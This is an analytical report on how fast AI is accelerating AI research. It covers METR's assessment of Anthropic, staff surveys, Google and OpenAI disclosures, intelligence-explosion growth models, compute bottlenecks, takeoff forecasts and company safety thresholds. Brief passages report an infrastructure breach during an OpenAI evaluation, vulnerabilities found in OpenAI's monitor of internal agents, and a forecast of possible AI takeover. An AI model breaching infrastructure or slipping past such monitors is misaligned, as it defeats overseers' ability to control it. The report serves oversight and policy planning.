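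Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate how much the eightfold increase in code had raised research output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and applied several standard economic models. One is the Cobb-Douglas model, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. If coding and all other work matter equally, and only coding has changed, eight times as much code multiplies a researcher's output by the square root of eight, or about 2.83. Every model he tried showed output more than doubling. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

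Even a figure of 2.83 would measure only how much the researchers speed up. AI progress speeds up by less, because experiments also need computing power.

Scores on internal tests are also hard to convert into estimates of how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make the same training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. The speedup grew seventeenfold in eleven months, far more than any estimate of the change in Anthropic's rate of progress.

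A threshold for AI's share of research activity needs to specify what it counts. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revisit their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than 50 percent of AI research. Anthropic has already passed 50 percent measured by merged code, but probably not measured by decisions about what to study, which people still make.

### Why staff estimates mislead

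Researchers' own estimates are the easiest evidence to collect on whether AI speeds up research, but METR's 2025 trial gave a strong reason to treat them with caution. The trial compared how long software developers took on tasks with and without AI tools. According to METR's summary, as reproduced by the mathematics site 3Blue1Brown, developers took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected to take 24% less time. Outside experts had expected an even larger speedup.

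The trial tested the tools of early 2025, so its 19% result is weak evidence of how useful AI is now. Its more lasting finding is that tasks took almost 1.6 times as long as the developers expected. If researchers who say AI doubles their speed were wrong by the same factor, their real gain would be about 28%.

Repeating the experiment has become harder. In a February update, METR (2026) explained that its follow-up trial lacked the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, and probably many of the most active AI users, so its new estimate was likely a lower bound on the speedup. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may have added to the problem, but METR mainly blamed developers' higher expectations of AI. As the tools become more useful, fewer people will agree to work without them.

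Anthropic has relied on staff surveys in its risk reports, including in February 2026, when it used one to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR reviewed that argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence either way. The sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and earlier METR research had shown that people rarely answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it, which a survey that asks only whether AI can replace a researcher would miss.

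The gains that Anthropic's staff report have grown quickly, but the figures come from different people answering different questions, so they do not form a trend. *wunan's Shortform* cites an early median of twofold and a mean above threefold among heavy users of AI, though wunan suspects that both are inflated. A later figure, for Mythos, was fourfold. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), informal reports had reached about twelvefold by November 2026.

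The speed-up is hard to measure partly because "four times as productive" can mean different things. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the strict reading is that Anthropic would be equally happy with no AI and staff who did everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking. The post considers it very unlikely that AI was helping that much. A researcher may instead be reporting the speed-up on tasks that suit AI. The employee who generated a thousand practice environments, for example, could truthfully report an enormous speed-up on work he would never otherwise have attempted at that scale. For this reason, METR (2026) asks separately about speed and about the value of what people produce in its survey of AI use, and still regards surveys as a flawed complement to other evidence.

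### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

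METR based its main estimate on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. dprkay puts the newer rate at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

| Estimate | Acceleration factor | Months of progress at the old rate, made in one year |
|---|---|---|
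| METR's main benchmark estimate | 1.9 | 23 |
| 95% interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 | 18 to 34 |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 | 17 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising | 24, with 16 or 36 unsurprising |

The 95% interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in one way of analyzing the data, and the choice of analysis matters at least as much. At an acceleration factor of 1.1, Anthropic would have gained about one extra month of progress in the past year, and at 2.9 almost two extra years. The main estimate is just under 2, so it would not have set off a trigger at 2, but the data are compatible with values well above and well below that.

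The 1.4 figure is the hardest to reconcile with "twice as fast". METR offers two explanations for the drop. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which made later gains look larger than they were. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so comparing it with them understates its progress. The first explanation would mean the true acceleration is below 1.9, while the second is consistent with 1.9.

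Mowshowitz notes that an earlier Anthropic estimate was about 1.7 and that recent unreleased models raised it to 1.9. The change is small compared with the interval, but an outsider who relies on public releases could miss it and underestimate the current pace.

These figures describe well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how closely they track real-world ability. The most capable models also score near the maximum on many of the benchmarks. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

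### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not contribute to the acceleration factor of 1.9. It thinks other factors unrelated to AI probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. METR guessed that AI was causing most of the acceleration as of October 2026, perhaps about 80%, but called that judgment substantially uncertain.

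Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert the guess into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. An acceleration factor of 1.9 means that progress is 90% faster than before. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times its old level (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Researchers must have sped up by much more than this, and Cotra roughly estimates their labor uplift at tenfold.

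*Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's earlier account of the Mythos Preview jump, in which the company was confident that the gains it could identify came from human research done without significant help from AI. Anthropic had interviewed the people involved but would not publish the details. This need not contradict METR, because people could have started an acceleration that AI later sustained. If so, AI's share went from small to dominant within months.

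nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a simpler explanation. The best score on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024. Their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025 instead, and it has been about constant since. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic may simply have reached the same stage of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

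This explanation fits the public scores well, accounting for both the size of Anthropic's speed-up and why the industry's best score has not sped up twice, to four times its original rate. It is also compatible with METR's view that other factors helped start the acceleration. The two accounts differ over what has kept progress fast during 2026, and on that question METR's case depends on evidence that outsiders cannot see. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) describes METR as citing no decisive evidence for the cause. If Anthropic's scores speed up again without another change in training methods, nostalgebraist's explanation will become much less plausible.

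### What Anthropic removed from the assessment

Anthropic could redact any information that was not public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Cotra, who read only the public version, notes that it also omits METR's reasons for crediting AI.

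Readers can therefore examine the benchmark trend but not the argument about its cause. METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not have ended the dispute, but other analysts could have proposed their own interpretations. Without that evidence, anyone who accepts the 80% figure is relying on METR's judgment.

There are reasons both to trust that judgment and to treat it with caution. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledges that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through, Anthropic canceled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR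 had reached any conclusion about this.

The public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described the speed-up from AI differently. The public version described a large speed-up that fell short of twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The wording mattered because Anthropic had its own early warning threshold, and METR writes in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that it thinks the company's July models may already have crossed it.

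If a government plans to change its security posture once AI speeds up research by a given factor, it needs to see the evidence that the public cannot see. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain METR's full report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. Confidential disclosure would let officials test METR's reasoning without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors, but it would not by itself persuade the public or a rival government that the acceleration was real.

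### Google DeepMind's opposite finding

In October 2026, Google published *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report on its new model. According to Decrypt's summary, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but the company found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer the work or contribute to it. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the earlier trend, and Google attributed this to more compute and to investment in its organization.

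The code figures from Google and Anthropic are compatible because they measure different things. Anthropic's 80% is the share of merged code that Claude writes, usually with an engineer directing and reviewing. Google's 88% is the share of changes in which a person played some part. A change that an AI writes and an engineer directs and checks would count toward both figures, so the two companies could have the same working habits.

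The two capability indexes do conflict, since both measure effect. Some of the gap may come from the choice of benchmarks and baseline periods. METR's estimates for Anthropic range from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analyses of much the same data, so separate indexes from two companies could easily differ by that much. Google's factor would also be lower if its earlier period already included the gains from reasoning training.

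But the companies may really differ. If nostalgebraist is right that OpenAI and Anthropic sped up a year apart, Google could be on its own schedule. Compute also seems to have played different roles, because Google credits it for Argon's high score while METR rules out faster growth in compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. The evidence that results differ because the companies use different measures is strongest for code and weakest for the rate of progress, where a real difference remains quite possible. To settle the question, one evaluator would need to apply the same index, with the same baseline period, to both companies' unreleased models.

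Google's own account soon became less clear. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much broader than research without people. AI could be a major factor in this sense even if Google's rate of progress had not changed, because the lab might have slowed down without it. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing a change since October. The article mentions a faster launch schedule, but a lab can release models more often by dividing the same progress into smaller steps.

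### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI's published figures on its own staff's use of AI, which Naam compared with METR's trend, cover other parts of Chan and colleagues' list. They measure activity in real work, which is messier than benchmark tasks, but they do not show how much sooner OpenAI's next model will arrive as a result.

OpenAI has also disclosed evidence on oversight in a short misalignment report, which dprkay links to, about a breach of its research infrastructure on 19 July during an evaluation called ExploitGym. The count of subversion incidents would include a breach like this. Separately, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents, and Bot Mutiny reports that they found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected production, but METR has not verified this. A company needs such monitoring more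 as it hands more research to agents, but monitoring can be weak at any speed of research.

Outsiders can gauge OpenAI's rate of progress from the scores of its released models, which show the 2024 speed-up that nostalgebraist describes. A later acceleration among its unreleased models would show up in these scores only after OpenAI released them.

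## Estimating how fast progress could go once research is automated

METR estimates that AI progress at Anthropic runs at about twice its earlier rate. To work out how much time it has, a government also has to judge whether that rate will hold, rise or fall as AI does more of the research. Many forecasters use versions of the same economic model to do this and disagree largely about which numbers to put into it.

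### The growth model

Let A stand for the quality of AI software, meaning how much useful work it does with a fixed amount of computing power. The model gives its growth rate as

growth rate of A = k × L^λ × A^(−β)

L is the amount of research labor, and k is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra labor helps. If λ is 1, twice the labor makes progress twice as fast. λ is normally below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate the same researchers can achieve.

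While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, L depends on A. Software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so the simplest assumption is that L grows in proportion to A. The formula then becomes

growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β)

Each doubling of A now takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before, so doublings get shorter and progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, while doublings get longer if β is larger. This formula quantifies the gap in Good's argument for an intelligence explosion.

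### Two worked cases

Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes 4 months. With β − λ = −0.25, each doubling takes 84% as long as the last, so successive doublings take 4, 3.4, 2.8 and 2.4 months, and so on. With β − λ = +0.25, each takes 19% longer than the last, so they take 4, 4.8, 5.7 and 6.7 months. The table gives the total time in months.

| Improvement in software | Doublings shorten (−0.25) | Doublings stay equal (0) | Doublings lengthen (+0.25) |
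|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.0 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 4 times | 7.4 | 8 | 8.8 |
| 16 times | 12.6 | 16 | 21.1 |
| 256 times | 18.9 | 32 | 63.4 |
| Unlimited | 25.1 | Never | Never |

The shortening doublings add up to 4 / (1 − 0.84), or about 25 months. Taken literally, the formula predicts infinitely good software at the end of that period. In reality, progress would run into constraints that the formula leaves out long before then, such as the weeks or months needed to train a new model, a shortage of chips, or a physical limit on how efficient software can be.

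The earlier rows are more useful for planning. Even when each doubling takes longer than the last, software becomes 16 times better in under two years, so a government that rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion may still have little time. If the first doubling takes 8 months instead of 4, all of these times double.

### How strong the feedback is

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether the returns to software research, λ/β in the notation above, are greater or less than one. If λ = 1 and β = 0.75, the returns are 1.33 and each doubling takes less time than the last, as in the first case. If the values are swapped, the returns are 0.75 and each doubling takes longer. Modest errors in either exponent can therefore reverse the forecast.

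Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, used the Anthropic findings to reassess each part of the loop:

- **Better models supply more research labor.** Anthropic's scores rose by about two years' worth of progress, and this brought much more labor than Davidson had expected. He now thinks this part of the loop is much stronger than he did. In the growth model, it would mean that doubling A more than doubles L, in which case progress can accelerate even if λ is somewhat below β.
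- **More labor produces more research effort.** Labor may help little if researchers are short of computing power for experiments. Davidson changed his mind only slightly here.
- **More effort produces better models.** Part of the recent speed-up seems to have come from progress being easier than before, so he thinks this part is a bit stronger too.

If AI did not supply the extra labor, progress sped up either because research effort yields more than people thought or because Anthropic sharply increased its hiring or its experiments. Davidson concludes that the evidence favors acceleration but that it "could still go either way".

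Epoch AI also considers an explosion plausible but uncertain. Earlier analyses used overly conservative estimates of software progress, and correcting them makes an explosion look more likely. But much of what counts as software progress may be better training data, or a few innovations that help more at larger scale. If so, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would find it harder to make improvements than past progress suggests.

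### The compute bottleneck

The growth model above has no term for the computing power that experiments need. The main objection to a rapid takeoff is that a company that gained a million AI researchers but no more chips would soon have far more ideas than it could test.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes Epoch AI's objection that if labor and experiments are complements, meaning that each is worth less without the other, software alone can drive an acceleration only until computing power runs short. Complementary inputs are common elsewhere in the economy, but Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of how complementary they are in AI research.

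Economists describe such cases with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula. If labor L and experiment compute K matter equally at the start, the pace of software progress is

Y = (½ L^ρ + ½ K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ (rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas model that Kwa used for coding, and extra labor always helps. When ρ is below zero, the pace cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ), however much labor the company adds. A forum version of the essay works through ρ = −0.2. The table compares that case with no complementarity and with stronger complementarity, holding compute fixed.

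| Research labor | Pace if ρ = 0 | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.8 times | 2.3 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 6.0 times | 3.3 times |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 32 times | 4 times |

The usual reply accepts that a ceiling exists but disputes how low it is. With ρ = −0.2, progress could run at several times today's pace before compute held it back much, and a year at six times the old pace would bring six years of progress. More efficient software also lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips, because training a test model of a given ability takes less computing power. But if the important discoveries appear only in the largest training runs, as Epoch AI suspects some do, these small experiments will not find them.

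Attempts to measure ρ have been inconclusive. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and fitted two versions of the CES formula, which gave diverging estimates of ρ.

Anthropic's findings count against only the most extreme form of the objection. Progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, so extra labor seems to help by itself. Davidson finds it more plausible that compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace, and he points out that the findings do not test this moderate view. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it was not confident of this, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

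If compute does become the limit, companies can't quickly fix that by buying more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the capacity of the largest data centers to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030, or about 17% a year. Better chips will make computing power grow faster than that. A company can also move chips from serving customers to research, but only once.

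### From doubled progress to tenfold labor

How close AI is to doing all the research depends on how much labor it already supplies. Cotra estimated that amount in November 2026 by working backwards from the doubling at Anthropic.

1. **From overall progress to software.** Overall progress combines software gains with growth in training compute. If software used to provide half of the progress, and training compute grows as before, software must improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2). If it provided two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.
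2. **From software to labor.** She assumes that labor and experiment compute matter about equally, as in the ρ = 0 column above. Software then speeds up by the square root of the increase in labor, so gains 2 to 3 times as fast require 4 to 9 times the labor.
3. **From the start of the speed-up to now.** Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the human workforce grows at its old rate. AI therefore has to contribute more and more just to keep progress at its new pace. After several months of this, Cotra thinks the necessary labor uplift may be about tenfold, though she considers substantially more or less plausible.

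A tenfold labor uplift means that every researcher does everything ten times as fast. This speeds up research more than having ten times as many researchers would, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done per hour as one.

Kwa had worked in the other direction in July, estimating a labor uplift of 2.83 from the eightfold rise in code, then lowering it to about 2.5 to account for problems with the data. He guessed that an uplift of about 3.5 would double the overall pace of research, while Cotra's figure was ten. His formula raises labor to the power 0.55, slightly more than Cotra's square root, and has no separate step for training compute or correction for easy improvements running out. Under Cotra's first two steps, an uplift of 2.83 would speed up software by 1.68 times and overall progress by 1.3 to 1.5 times.

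Kwa's starting point is also shaky. Developers in METR's early-2025 trial wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If AI-written code takes 1.5 times as many lines as human code and half of it has almost no value, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 2.7-fold, and a researcher's output rises only about 1.6 times. Anthropic could check both assumptions against its own code.

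The weakest step in Cotra's calculation, from software gains to labor, assumes that experiment compute stayed on its old trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute, and that a company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to let them run more experiments. If Anthropic's researchers had twice the experiment compute implied by the old trend, the software gains would require only 2 to 4.5 times the labor under Cotra's formula. If labor and compute are strong complements instead, with ρ = −0.5, the same gains would require about 6 to 42 times the labor. Changing the assumptions in the other steps would affect the answer much less.

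Cotra notes that her tenfold figure fits the twelvefold speed-up Anthropic's staff report. This is weak support, because the staff gave their answers as emoji reactions in informal Slack polls. Tadepalli suggests asking instead what a company would give up to keep its AI. He calculates that even a sevenfold uplift would imply that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, to losing its best models. He doubts that its researchers would agree.

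OpenAI did ask its own researchers a question like this. The median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount to keep using the best current AI rather than GPT-5.2, an older model. Tadepalli converts these answers into an uplift of about 1.3. That probably understates the total uplift, because the researchers were comparing current AI with an older model rather than with no AI. Even so, 1.3 is so far below ten that either the two companies differ greatly or at least one of the methods is badly wrong.

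Google DeepMind's recent results are also consistent with a smaller uplift. Tadepalli notes that DeepMind has largely closed the gap in public models. If internal AI were now the main source of progress, a lab with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. Google had more compute, so this is only indirect evidence about Anthropic.

### Forecasts of when AI will take over the research

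The best-known forecast of a fast takeoff is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). They later explained in a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

Their group, the AI Futures Project, has since revised its forecasts regularly. Its original model used METR's time horizons to predict when AI could take over coding, but nobody knew what time horizon full automation would require. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore preferred coding uplift, which measures how much AI speeds up software engineers. They estimate how long the uplift minus one takes to double, then extrapolate to the level at which a company would rather lose its human engineers than stop using AI for coding. Switching to this method in August changed their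 forecast dates only slightly.

METR's report changed these forecasts much more. In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before November, even the most bullish of them had given this only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

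The forecasters based the 2027 date on several methods. Extrapolating the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating the uplift reported by Anthropic's staff gives mid-2028. When the forecasters ran their full model and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. They got a later date when they also required the runs to show AI speeding up progress by only 1.2 times in May 2026.

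These methods are less independent than they look, since most start from METR's estimate or from data about the same company. The full model also had a poor record. Three months earlier, its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's report implied. Keeping only the runs that fit the new data does not fix the model if its structure is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusion. Others had also expected a smaller speed-up; according to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

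Changing one assumption in the model can move the projected date when AI surpasses top experts by more than a year and a half. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, separates two kinds of research judgment. The first is knowing whether a result from a small experiment will carry over to a large training run, which a company can check. The second is knowing whether the thing being measured matters in real use, which is much harder to check. The projected date is June 2027 if AI improves at both as quickly as Lifland and colleagues assume, and February 2029 if it improves at the second only a sixth as fast.

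Other forecasters have also moved their dates earlier. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

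Sarma and colleagues recommend treating these forecasts as scenarios to prepare for rather than dates to plan around. They want independent institutions to test the influential takeoff models and compare their predictions with what happens, as scientists do with climate models. The AI Futures Project's account of its missed forecast is a start, but it isn't independent because it comes from the people who built the model.

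### METR's pilot study of forecasters

Before any of these revisions, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute had asked 8 people with experience in AI forecasting or research, and 10 "superforecasters" with strong records on general questions, about a threefold acceleration. The forecasters gave the probability that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as large a relative increase in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines spending on computing with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the compute and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold.

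The experts' median probability for a threefold acceleration was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups assumed that AI outperformed people on open-ended, month-long research projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. High scores on day-long research tasks would have changed few forecasts, because many forecasters already expected them by 2027. Strong results on month-long projects could bring the two groups' forecasts closer together, but both would still think a threefold acceleration unlikely.

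The forecasters disagreed much more about what would follow. For each of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling of world energy use in a single year, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. The gap remained even when the forecasters assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that human-level general AI had arrived, while the superforecasters expected technical barriers and human intervention to limit the damage.

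METR describes the results as only suggestive, because the sample was small and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The forecasts also date from August 2025, before most of the acceleration at Anthropic. A two-year period of threefold progress would now have to begin almost immediately to meet the study's definition, so an acceleration starting in 2028 would be too late to count.

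### Two camps that explain the same evidence

At the CSET workshop in July 2025, participants with strong views formed two groups, according to Toner and colleagues. One expected rapid progress to highly automated research and then to AI far more capable than people. The other expected slower progress that would level off while AI still fell short of people in some important areas. Participants often talked past each other because they pictured the process of automation differently. The report describes four such pictures:

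- **Explosion.** AI's boost to productivity rises from perhaps 20% to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond, and faster progress soon removes each remaining bottleneck.
- **Fizzle.** AI automates more and more of the research, but each round of effort brings too little improvement to keep the process going.
- **Amdahl's law.** Some tasks stay with people and set the overall speed. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the other 20% at their old pace, research would go only five times as fast.
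- **Expanding pie.** Each time AI takes over some tasks, further progress turns out to need new kinds of human work. Research may go very quickly, but people remain central to it.

The participants doubted that new data would settle the dispute in advance, because each camp can explain away results that seem to favor the other. For example, AI models had trouble using a mouse and keyboard at the time of the workshop. People who expected slow progress could see this as evidence of limited intelligence, while people who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict a sudden improvement once those were fixed. Similarly, the fast camp can point to the growing share of tasks that AI handles, and the slow camp can reply that AI is taking the easy tasks first and will soon run out of them.

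The growth model shows a similar problem. In the worked cases, software becomes four times better after 7.4 months if the doublings are shortening and after 8.8 months if they are lengthening. This 1.4-month gap is smaller than many of the errors in today's measurements. By the time software is 16 times better, the gap has grown to 8.5 months and is easy to see, but a government that waited for it would have let the first year pass.

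Evidence about the hardest tasks may also arrive late. Toner and colleagues divide the work of AI research into levels, from engineering through experiments and new ideas up to strategy and leadership. They expect little data on the highest levels until shortly before full automation. To partly make up for this, they suggest measuring how long AI takes to move from each level to the next.

### Warning time under each view

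Automating AI research would not immediately make AI better than people at everything else. Toner and colleagues think there could be a lag if AI needs a lot of new data, or slow trial and error in the physical world, to learn other kinds of work. Tadepalli makes a similar point against the AI Futures Project, arguing that METR's findings concern AI research and are little evidence of how easily gains there will spread to other fields. Forecasters therefore usually expect AI to take over AI research before it surpasses every expert.

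The table shows how many months there would be to respond under each view. The count starts in early December 2026 for forecasts given as dates, and from when the forecaster made the forecast for those given as lengths of time.

| View | What arrives at the end | Warning time in months |
|---|---|---|
| Growth model, doublings shorten | Software 16 times better than at full automation | 13 after full automation |
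| Growth model, doublings lengthen | The same | 21 after full automation |
| Lifland and colleagues, full model matched to METR's estimate | Superhuman AI researcher | 2 |
| Lifland and colleagues, simpler extrapolations | Superhuman AI researcher | 7 to 18 |
| Lifland and colleagues, overall judgment | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 13 or less, with a probability of 35–65% |
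| Cotra, simple extrapolation if the acceleration compounds | Superintelligence | Less than 12 |
| Christiano, as reported by Mowshowitz | Potential takeover by AI | 6 to 12 |
| ronbodkin | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 26, or 6 with faster gains in judgment |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | Up to 37, plausibly 13 or less |
| Tadepalli | Superintelligence | Probably more than 13 |
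| Forecasters in METR's pilot study | Six years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate | 24 from the start of a threefold acceleration, which experts thought 20% likely and superforecasters 8% |
| Slower camp at the CSET workshop | AI levels off below human performance in some key areas | No deadline |

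## Thresholds companies have written, and what happened when one was approached

A warning time is useful only if someone notices when it begins. The leading AI companies have each defined the point at which they think automated research calls for stronger precautions, so a government could count the warning time from when a company reports reaching it. In 2026 Anthropic came close to its threshold, and the company and its outside reviewer gave different answers about whether its models had crossed it.

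### What the three frameworks measure

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a voluntary policy that lists dangerous capabilities and the precautions for each. All three cover automated AI research but measure it differently. The table uses the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July. The other entries come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, which the companies may have reworded since.

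| Threshold | Quantity | Baseline | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, full substitution | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost | Its own research staff | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Outside review if the risk report is heavily redacted; delay only in situations that depend on competitors |
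| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Overall AI progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | The fastest sustained rate without much help from AI, and the rate expected without it | The same | The same |
| OpenAI, High | AI helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | The same researchers in 2024 | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Stronger security |
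| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new model generation in a fifth of the usual time, sustained for several months | Progress in 2024 | The same | A halt to development until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of a model makes AI progress substantially faster | Historical rates | Google DeepMind | Stronger security and a safety review |
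| Google DeepMind, automation | A model could do all the work of any AI research team at Google, at similar cost | Google's research teams | Google DeepMind | Still stronger security and a safety review |

A company whose progress had doubled would meet Anthropic's acceleration threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's fivefold one. Google DeepMind's framework gives no number, so whether the company had met that threshold would depend on what Google DeepMind considers substantial. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of Google's levels as not reached, which fits Google's finding of no significant speed-up. FutureSearch estimates about a 31% chance that Google will report a crossing before the end of 2027.

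### How Anthropic defines a doubling

Under Anthropic's policy, progress has doubled when the company achieves in one year what would have taken two years at the baseline rate. For example, if compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. At double that rate of progress, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year, not 18-fold. Making researchers twice as productive would not be enough. The February wording, which referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, could have meant doubling either researcher productivity or overall progress. Anthropic specified in April that it meant overall progress.

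The July version also requires progress to be twice as fast as the best rate Anthropic sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. Progress must also be twice as fast as the company would expect without AI's help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

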